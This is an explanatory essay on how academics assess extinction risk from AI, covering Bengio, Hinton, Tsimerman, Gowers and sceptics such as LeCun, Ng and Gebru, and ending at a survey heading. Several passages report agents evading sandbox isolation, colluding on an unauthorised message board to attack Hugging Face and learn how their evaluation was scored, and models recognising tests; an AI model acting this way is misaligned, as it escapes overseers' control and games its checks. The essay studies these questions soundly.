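Yoshua Bengio set out his reasoning in *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023). The paper argues that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle be as intelligent as a person. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it has more memory and can exchange information far faster. If such a system pursued goals by itself, and those goals did not include the well-being of humanity, it could do catastrophic harm. A single person who wanted a disaster could also give the system a destructive goal. Perfect alignment would not prevent this, because the system would be doing what its user intended.

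Bengio responded by trying to build a useful AI that has no goals. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with about $30 million from donors, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but take no actions. A developer could use it to screen the actions of an AI agent. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each action the agent proposed would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was above a set limit.

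The plan depends on those estimates staying accurate for actions unlike anything in the training data, the old problem of distributional shift. It also depends on companies agreeing to slow their agents down. But unlike most public warnings, it is a research programme that can fail in ways people would notice.

In August 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig jointly wrote in support of a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it, but a year later he signed a milder law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

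### What they signed together

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree to one. Bengio and Russell headed the list of signatories. John Hopfield, the Princeton physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize with Hinton, also signed. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

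No leading laboratory announced a pause. The letter attracted enormous attention, but it reflected academics' beliefs less accurately than the headlines suggested. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Many had signed because they disliked the reckless competition between companies or wanted to start a debate, and few had expected a pause.

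Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the organisers, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern.

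Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the statement. So did Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning; the philosophers David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer; and several people who had built up the academic field, including Steinhardt, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, and continued to build the technology. At least 15 signatories listed posts at the University of Toronto, Hinton's university, which is a lot for one institution. Colleagues persuade each other, so the number of signatures overstates the number of independent judgements.

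The sentence mentions extinction explicitly, so it is much better evidence of what its signers believed than the 2015 letter, which anyone who wanted reliable software could endorse. But it gives no probability. Someone who thought the chance was 1% could honestly sign it, since a 1% chance of extinction would still deserve a lot of attention.

The statement clearly had some effect on politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address that September. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It is less clear how much of this the statement caused, because ministers had also used ChatGPT, and the British prime minister had met the heads of the three companies a few days before the statement came out.

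The professors' most detailed joint text, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, appeared in *Science* in May 2024. In it, Bengio, Hinton, Andrew Yao and 22 others, including Russell, Song, Dragan and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, warned that unchecked progress could end in large-scale loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, a range that includes ETO's broad count. They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, and developers to show that a potentially dangerous model was safe before going ahead with it.

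*Science* published the article the day before a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. The companies had negotiated those promises beforehand, so the article did not cause them. The leading developers did not publicly commit to the one-third figure.

Later appeals went further. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 Bengio, Hinton and Yao joined other Western and Chinese experts in urging governments to act and proposing global funds for independent research on technical checks. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio joined more than 1,000 people in demanding a ban on developing superintelligence. The proposed ban had no end date, unlike the six-month pause sought in 2023. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, it would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that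 development could be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

### The reports Bengio chairs

At Bletchley Park, governments also agreed to support a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do and how dangerous it is, and Bengio became its chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by a full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and another in February 2026.

Unlike the open letters, these reports have an expert panel with members nominated by countries, cite research for their claims, and do not recommend particular policies. They also have to describe disagreement. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

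The 2026 edition drew on 100 experts and was 220 pages long. Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio* highlights its warning that AI's growing scientific ability has increased the threat of new biological weapons, and its account of AI's use in real cyberattacks. Testing models before release is also becoming harder, because the models increasingly recognise that they are being studied. Bengio told Transformer that people could not be "in total denial" now that empirical evidence was appearing. He also thought efforts to reduce the risks were lagging, even though companies had promised more over the past year.

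Nobody has traced a particular law to these reports. They have given governments a shared account of the evidence, not written by any company, and have been available for discussion at successive summits. But leaders at the Paris summit that received the first full edition talked more about investment than about safety, so the report plainly did not set the agenda there.

### Tsimerman leaves mathematics

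Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in July 2026. He then announced, at 38, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety.

One of his reasons was that he expected to become redundant. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had always loved being the first to solve a hard problem. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for a career that might not exist.

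The other reason was fear of extinction, which predated the medal. Tsimerman had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch of Berkeley, who had helped organise the first reliability workshop in 2016, took up sceptics' common question of how AI could actually kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every such event by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who.

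| Who intends to kill? | Critch and Tsimerman's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots outcompete people, cover farmland with solar panels, and let them starve |
| States | Drones with automatic "red lines" turn small border incidents into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with its government releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine |
| Individuals | People practise atrocities in simulated worlds until some want to commit them |
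| AI itself | An AI system forms the intention |

The five classes are defined to cover every possibility, so Critch and Tsimerman conclude that people must prevent all five to survive. They do not present any of the events as inevitable. They wrote the stories to make the subject easier to raise, because even people who find such scenarios sensible may feel odd being the first to mention them.

A story can show that a route to extinction is coherent, but a detailed story is never very likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the full scenario has only an 11% chance. For the starvation scenario to happen, robots would have to become cheap, win legal rights, vote, and take over most of the economy, and people would have to allow it at every stage. But there may be many other routes to extinction that nobody has written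 down.

Tsimerman first planned to work at OpenAI. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he called AI safety the most important issue of our time and thought a machine-learning laboratory was the best place to work on it. His decision drew harsh criticism, according to *Zukunft der Mathematik* in the German magazine Spektrum. Less than six weeks later, he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and where he is scientific director.

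*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) gives the institute's purpose as developing "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring the risks of AI. Tsimerman wants to learn how to tell, from the numbers inside a neural network, what the network has learned and how it makes decisions. He also hopes mathematicians can prove that systems made up of many AI agents won't act in unintended ways. He argued publicly for this approach in December in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026).

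Mathematicians have proved useful things about AI, but a proof covers only the system its assumptions describe. The guarantee in the off-switch theorem, for instance, fails once the human makes enough mistakes. A theorem about real agents would need assumptions that engineers could check.

Tsimerman, one of the most distinguished academics to take up AI safety, has chosen to do it outside a university, at MAISI. MAISI will run seminars, working groups and guest lectures like a mathematics department, with a first full research semester in January 2027. But Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that it will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, independent of any larger institution, and ready to skip peer review and publish in lecture notes and blogs. Tsimerman thinks there isn't time for the usual process.

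### The medallists' letter and Gowers

On 8 September 2026, the week MAISI launched, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026), one of the 25 and probably the best-known living mathematician, invited others to sign. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people did so within a week.

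The title refers to a difference between what AI companies and mathematicians want, not to AI systems with the wrong goals. The medallists argued that solving problems is only a tool for reaching "conceptual understanding and insight", and that companies that mass-produce proofs to show off their models could damage the human culture that produces understanding.

*25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) quotes a line describing the mathematicians' dispute over AI as part of "broader alignment issues" that affect other professions and society as a whole. Tao had also complained that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. The declaration shows that eminent academics distrust AI companies, but a mathematician could sign it while thinking the risk of extinction was zero.

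People on both sides of the industry objected. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before, for example when computers began to help with proofs, and that interpreting AI's results will be another such change.

Tsimerman and Timothy Gowers, two of the mathematicians who have engaged most publicly with extinction risk, did not sign the letter. Gowers is a Fields medallist at Cambridge whose research group works on automatic theorem proving. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. But he wrote that some mathematicians, himself included, care about solving problems at least as much as about understanding, and he did not want to tell them their temperament was wrong.

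A month later, Gowers (2026) took up extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He admits that he had avoided the subject for years. Climate change was his "anxiety of choice", and he was afraid that reading about AI would leave him with moral duties he would rather not have. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without trying to do something about it.

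In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Gowers mainly argued at the time that an AI would need to want to kill us, and that it was far from clear that AI could want anything. The recording was never released, and Gowers suspects this was because he raised only the objections people think of when they first hear the argument, all of which have well-known replies. Russell had published one such reply in 2014, arguing that a machine doesn't need human-like desires to resist correction, only a task and enough competence to see that interference would stop it from completing the task.

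Tsimerman's invitation to join MAISI's scientific advisory panel made Gowers think harder. He accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he reasoned, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The arithmetic is correct (0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million), but nobody can measure the 0.1%. If the real reduction is a thousandth of that, the expected number falls to about 8,000. Gowers reports that Tsimerman expects an international treaty to do far more for safety than mathematics could, at least in the short term.

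While Gowers was writing his post, in September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly warned of human extinction. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, then wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Gowers started his post again after learning more about how OpenAI's agents had broken into the Hugging Face platform that July, and after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He finished the book within a day and thought it better than he had expected.

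He still gives no figure of his own and says he is far too uncertain to recommend a position. He hopes only that people who dismiss the risk will learn of the replies to their objections. His conversion is therefore less dramatic than Hinton's or Bengio's, and perhaps more typical.

### The argument, step by step

The professors emphasise different parts of the argument, but most would accept something like the following version. Each step assumes the earlier ones hold.

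| Step | What evidence there is | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass people at most intellectual work, perhaps soon | Very rapid progress, most visibly in mathematics | Whether it extends to planning, persuasion and running organisations |
| Developers won't reliably give it the goals they intend | Many systems that exploit a score or break rules in tests | Whether training methods improve in time |
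| A capable system with a wrong goal will resist correction | Theorems about idealised agents, and some misbehaviour by real ones | Whether real systems will pursue goals so consistently |
| People will fail to stop it | Little, though models that recognise tests are harder to check | Nearly everything |
| The result will be extinction or a permanent loss of control | None directly | Everything, with scenarios and analogies as a guide |

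The evidence for rapid progress is by far the strongest, and it has grown most since 2023. In 2025 AI still struggled with some competition problems meant for high-school students. By September 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023 people could dismiss Hinton's new timetable by arguing that language models couldn't reason, but that objection no longer holds.

The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to both goals and resistance. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. This is evidence that agents can cooperate to evade restrictions. But their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, which resembles the badly specified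 objective Russell described more than a bid for survival or power. People also discovered what had happened.

Researchers have almost nothing to measure for the last two steps. Hinton's analogy between more and less intelligent beings draws on animals and people, which evolved to compete, and nobody knows whether it applies to machines that people train. The scenarios help readers imagine a catastrophe but not estimate its probability. Two researchers could accept every experimental result in the field and still disagree completely about whether people would lose control.

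This is why the estimates vary so much. Someone who gives the five steps chances of 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 40% arrives at about 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range. Giving every step 50% results in 3%, and giving every step 95% results in 77%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while LeCun considers such a disaster much less likely than nuclear war. Estimates also differ because some people count only extinction as "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

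The call for urgent action also assumes that companies won't slow down enough by themselves. There is some evidence for this, since none of the leading laboratories stopped when Bengio and Russell asked them to in 2023. Whether a law or a treaty could stop them is a political question, and winning a Turing Award or a Fields Medal doesn't give anyone special insight into it.

Deliberate misuse is a simpler way for AI to cause disaster, because it requires a capable system and someone who wants to do harm, but not a system that has a mistaken goal and resists correction. The *International AI Safety Report* has some of its firmest evidence on misuse. Humanity is also more likely to recover from this kind of disaster. If an engineered pathogen killed a tenth of humanity, that would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. The evidence on misuse therefore supports the professors' warnings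 of catastrophe better than their warnings of extinction.

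## Which academics reject the focus on catastrophe, and why?

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He and Andrew Ng of Stanford think AI is much less dangerous than the warnings suggest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect society to adopt AI slowly enough to govern it by ordinary means. Timnit Gebru, Émile Torres and other critics associated with AI ethics think talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already harming.

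Few of these critics think AI is harmless. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, posted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, thought the post was useful for showing what employees of AI companies believe. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that scenario. He thinks AI is already doing harm and that the constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse.

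### Can current methods produce a dangerous machine?

LeCun, a professor at New York University, left Meta to found AMI Labs. He still considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His company is building world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and can use those predictions to plan.

One of his reasons is that text contains too little information about the world. In talks he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train a very large language model. The child has also learned to handle objects, which a model trained only on text has never done.

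LeCun's earlier predictions about language models have not held up well. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that pushing a table moves an object on it. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly.

In 2023 he gave a mathematical reason to expect long answers to fail. Suppose each word a model produces has a small probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The probability that an answer of n words is still correct is then

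(1 − e)ⁿ

If each word has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-word answer about 0.005%. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could solve the problem. But his formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Current systems check their own work, run programs to test it, and start again when something fails. Since AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, which takes a very long chain of correct reasoning, this argument is no longer very reassuring.

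LeCun's other argument doesn't depend on what language models can do. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Humans evolved that desire as competitive social animals, and a machine built by engineers need not have it. Russell replied with his argument about the robot fetching coffee. LeCun answered that people clever enough to build such a machine would hardly be foolish enough to give it a dangerous objective without safeguards.

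The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 challenges LeCun's view that people would be too sensible to build capable agents without adequate safeguards. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls such incidents "totally preventable". He says that OpenAI's agents did what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but if so, one of the world's leading AI companies built capable agents without adequate safeguards. His own research could also make Russell's argument more relevant, because a system that plans towards an objective is closer to the agent in Russell's textbook than a text predictor is.

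Ng's opposition predates ChatGPT. In 2000 he and Russell wrote one of the first papers on reward learning, but by 2015 Ng was comparing fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison made sense when capable AI agents seemed distant, but companies now use them.

Andrew Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). His conclusion hadn't changed by September 2026, when he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science".

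Ng's figure of one in 10 million is a million times lower than the bottom of Hinton's range, and it requires great confidence. The professors' argument has five steps, from AI surpassing people at most intellectual work to a disaster nobody survives. If extinction requires all five and the first has a 90% chance, each of the other four must have a chance of about 2% to produce Ng's figure. He might object to dividing the problem this way, and someone who finds the later steps absurd could accept such numbers, but they have no more data behind them than Hinton's do.

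### Who gains from the warnings?

Ng also accuses large companies of exaggerating the danger to get publicity and rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. Constantin found people imitating Coxon's post but no sign of a coordinated campaign. She also points out that the European Union's AI Act already mentions loss of control alongside risks Ng takes seriously, such as cyberattacks and accidents in critical sectors. This shows legislators thought the risk worth covering, but it is hardly evidence that they were right.

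LeCun disagrees with Ng about the publicity. He thinks AI executives who warn of extinction are terrifying the public and running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He attributes their warnings to sincere belief, in particular to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long treated AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. He calls the movement "super toxic" and says its followers at AI companies suffer from paranoia.

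Either explanation could be true of some people, but neither shows that the warnings are false. Hinton no longer works for Google and Bengio runs a nonprofit, so commercial interests don't easily explain their views. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models are the wrong approach, and Ng has spent years building businesses that invest in AI or teach people to use it.

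Ng also worries, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, that the warnings are scaring young people away from AI. This could be a real harm even if the danger were also real. Some students may instead study AI safety because the danger alarms them.

### AI as a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will depend largely on how quickly institutions change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

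Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, making useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. A model may improve in months, but a company still has to build a reliable product with it, and customers must learn to use that product and reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electric motors at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned buildings and production lines that had been arranged around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can kill people, because hospitals and regulators demand evidence before they trust a new system.

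This delay matters for safety because it gives people time to discover faults. Narayanan and Kapoor think a company would want to see a system perform reliably in less important work before putting it in charge of something important. In the usual catastrophe story, the company skips this step and learns too late that the system is misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor also think alignment gets too much attention as a defence. Engineers can limit a system's permissions, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other software that might fail.

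Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or phishing, so training a language model to refuse will either miss many criminals or block many legitimate users. An email filter can use more information, such as who sent the message and where its links lead. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to strengthen such defences. They oppose policies that try to restrict powerful models to a few organisations, partly because those policies concentrate power and leave society more fragile if one of the few systems fails.

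They also distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but nobody has comparable data on civilisations that built superhuman AI. This objection applies to Ng's estimate of one in 10 million as much as to Hinton's estimate of 10%.

Their account is weakest when applied to the company that builds the AI. A hospital may wait years before using a new model, but an AI developer can use it the same day to write code or run experiments, without asking a regulator or a customer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, so slow adoption elsewhere did not prevent the attack. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a company could develop a much more dangerous system before the rest of the economy had adjusted to the previous one.

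In a 2025 joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the magazine *Asterisk* that a much stronger form of AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether such AI is coming soon, and whether it would get past the bottlenecks that slowed earlier inventions. Someone who expects it within two years can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's history of electricity and still be very worried.

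Even so, their remedies don't depend on their forecast. Limited permissions, monitoring and independent audits would be useful against an agent whose goal is to escape, one whose goal is only to get a better score, and a criminal using either.

### The objection from AI ethics

Gebru is best known for research on bias in face recognition and for a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. She says Google fired her over that paper, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

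Critics like Gebru are concerned with harm that has already happened. Their main complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument, is that money, talent and attention are limited, so a society that puts improbable future disasters first will postpone justice for people suffering now. Safety researchers have sometimes encouraged this fear. Silva quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about present dangers by saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton, asked about the risks Gebru had described, said he considered machines smarter than people a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

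Gebru and Torres, a philosopher, also object to where the ideas came from. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, the movements hope that technology will transform humanity, and several give great moral weight to people who might live in the distant future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the argument that these ideas grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the racist and ableist attitudes of eugenics survive among people trying to build artificial general intelligence. In this view, companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

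In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that people who want to build superhuman AI as fast as possible and people who fear it will kill everyone got their views from the same ideologies, though they usually regard each other as opponents. Both groups assume that superhuman AI is possible and will decide humanity's future. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball makes a related complaint about news coverage. He thinks that arguing over the probability of catastrophe concedes too much, because the AI industry chose the question. He cites Bender's complaint about whom journalists treat as experts.

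Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which gets less attention than their historical one. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes their paper, from early eugenics to its call for well-scoped systems. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a translation program because they know what it is for, but can't test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list all the conditions in which it must work. Many safety researchers would agree, and would add that companies are building general systems anyway, so someone has to find ways to make them less dangerous.

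### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Researchers can test at least part of the Distraction Argument. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which they still considered more pressing. That is good evidence about the public, but a foundation with a fixed budget, unlike a survey participant, has to choose between applicants.

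Ethics papers kept their share across the ten conferences Silva studied, so safety research did not displace ethics research overall. But at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences alone, ethics papers had fallen to 4.2% of the total by 2025, while safety papers had reached 6.4%.

The critics have a stronger case on company policy. AI developers have frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Silva finds that most of these cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. A developer could reply that many countries already ban discrimination in hiring and housing, but those laws usually apply to whoever uses the model, and someone it has unfairly rejected may not know a model was involved.

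The historical argument is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. An idea can have ugly origins and still be true, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of progress in language models, which has nothing to do with eugenics. The history is more relevant to who sets priorities. Bostrom's 1996 email is good reason to ask whose lives the field's founders had in mind, and researchers who claim to protect all of humanity ought to be able to answer.

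Safety researchers, in turn, complain that ethicists often recommend justice or inclusion without saying what an engineer should change in a model or its training data. Roytburg and Miller call this the Scoping Argument. It is a fair criticism of some papers, but not of the field as a whole, which has also produced precise measures of error rates for different groups. Sometimes the right remedy is not to use the system, which requires no change to the model.

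### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

The people most worried about existential risk built many of their own institutions. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues call them an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company on the advice of people in the movement, and reads the movement's research online in the evenings. Each activity leads to the next, so the student may rarely have to defend the central ideas to anyone who doubts them.

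This independence had advantages when most computer scientists weren't interested in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths. This description fits the early specialists better than the current field, because most safety papers at the main conferences in 2026 had no recorded link to a specialist safety organisation or funder.

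Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research by mapping who writes papers with whom. They found 6,442 papers on safety, ethics or both, and studied the 4,564 authors who had written at least two. They report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties are between researchers in the same field. The figure is 73.5% for ties involving safety researchers and 68.2% for ties involving ethics researchers.

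Those three percentages make the division look sharper than it is. Of the 4,564 authors, 1,233 were classified as purely safety researchers, 1,003 as purely ethics researchers, and 2,328, or 51%, as mixed. But the percentages are consistent with each other only if nearly every tie counted is between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher or between two people in the same camp, so the calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. The 51% probably overstates how many people work in both fields, though, because it depends on keywords, and a safety researcher whose abstract mentions fairness once could count as mixed.

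Safety and ethics researchers remain divided. If they had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half of the counted ties would have been within one camp, but the actual share is far higher. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many co-authorship steps separate one researcher from another. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

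They also warn that the connection between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people, since the most connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from a few extremely prolific authors and would exist even if the two groups got on perfectly.

### What the papers say about people

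Silva found that only 246 of 2,182 safety papers (11.3%) mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 3,286 of 4,226 ethics papers (77.8%). A single sentence was enough for a paper to count. The safety share was almost the same in 2020–22 (10.6%) as in 2023–25, despite the field's rapid growth.

The definitions account for some of this gap. Silva did not count a paper as mentioning harm to people if it mentioned only catastrophic risk, although a catastrophe would harm them. Most work on social bias in language models went into the ethics class from the start. A paper on how a model stores facts may also be useful for safety without mentioning harm to people.

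The difference in evidence between safety and ethics papers is harder to dismiss. About 1% of safety papers use data from human participants, compared with 9.8% of ethics papers. For evidence from deployed systems, the shares are 0.8% and 4.8%, and for audits they are 0.4% and 4.9%. Researchers who measure only the model can miss harm their own safeguards cause. Silva lists papers which found that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, can work badly for speakers of African American English. These findings were framed and published as ethics research, although the faults were in safety measures.

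The same data also count against the idea that academic safety research is preoccupied with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) are mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Abstracts don't show why researchers chose their topics, and some may study interpretability because they fear extinction. But critics and supporters are both wrong if they assume that most conference papers on safety deal directly with catastrophe.

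### The case for a broader idea of safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. LeCun illustrates the third problem. He told Forlini that many people who work in AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism.

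They instead treat AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering that made aircraft, medicines and nuclear power less dangerous. Most of the work they reviewed fits this description. Research on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, research on keeping an agent within limits resembles control theory, and research on adversarial attacks resembles computer security. Papers that directly discuss existential risk belong to the smallest of the review's eight groups. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar conclusion from the definition of the field.

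The review shows only how often peer-reviewed papers dealt with existential risk before November 2023, not how important that risk is. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because aircraft became safe partly through investigators learning from crashes, and nobody could learn from an extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accept that existential risk deserves study, but they want it to be one subject within AI safety, examined by people with a wider range of views.

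### Five professors in September 2026

Academics outside the main dispute often combine these positions. A week after Coxon's post, UW News asked five University of Washington professors how alarming they found the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents (*Q&A*, 2026).

Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, was somewhat alarmed because companies were connecting complex systems without standard safeguards and auditing, not because she feared a runaway machine. She said the results would not surprise security experts. Noah Smith, the university's vice provost for AI, said people had heard that the beast got out of its cage but knew too little about the cage. He pointed to Anthropic's finding that the model's behaviour depended heavily on the tools and access it had. Aylin Caliskan thought people should expect unforeseen exploits by default when such systems interact.

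Ryan Calo, a law professor, was suspicious of the timing. He wondered whether OpenAI wanted its models to seem as frightening as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted to look important before Nvidia bought it, but he still found the behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah partly agreed with Gebru that AI companies use fear to distract people from present problems, but he also agreed with Hinton about the security threat. He saw no contradiction between these views, and feared that people might not have time to repair the damage from a serious attack.

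A university press office chose these five people, so they can't represent the profession. All five took the incidents seriously, but Roesner, Smith and Calo each had doubts about how companies or the media had presented them.

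## What do machine-learning researchers believe about existential risk?

Several groups have surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers about their views. In the longest-running series, the median researcher put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%. In another survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. The same people could have given both answers, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about another risk.

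### The AI Impacts surveys

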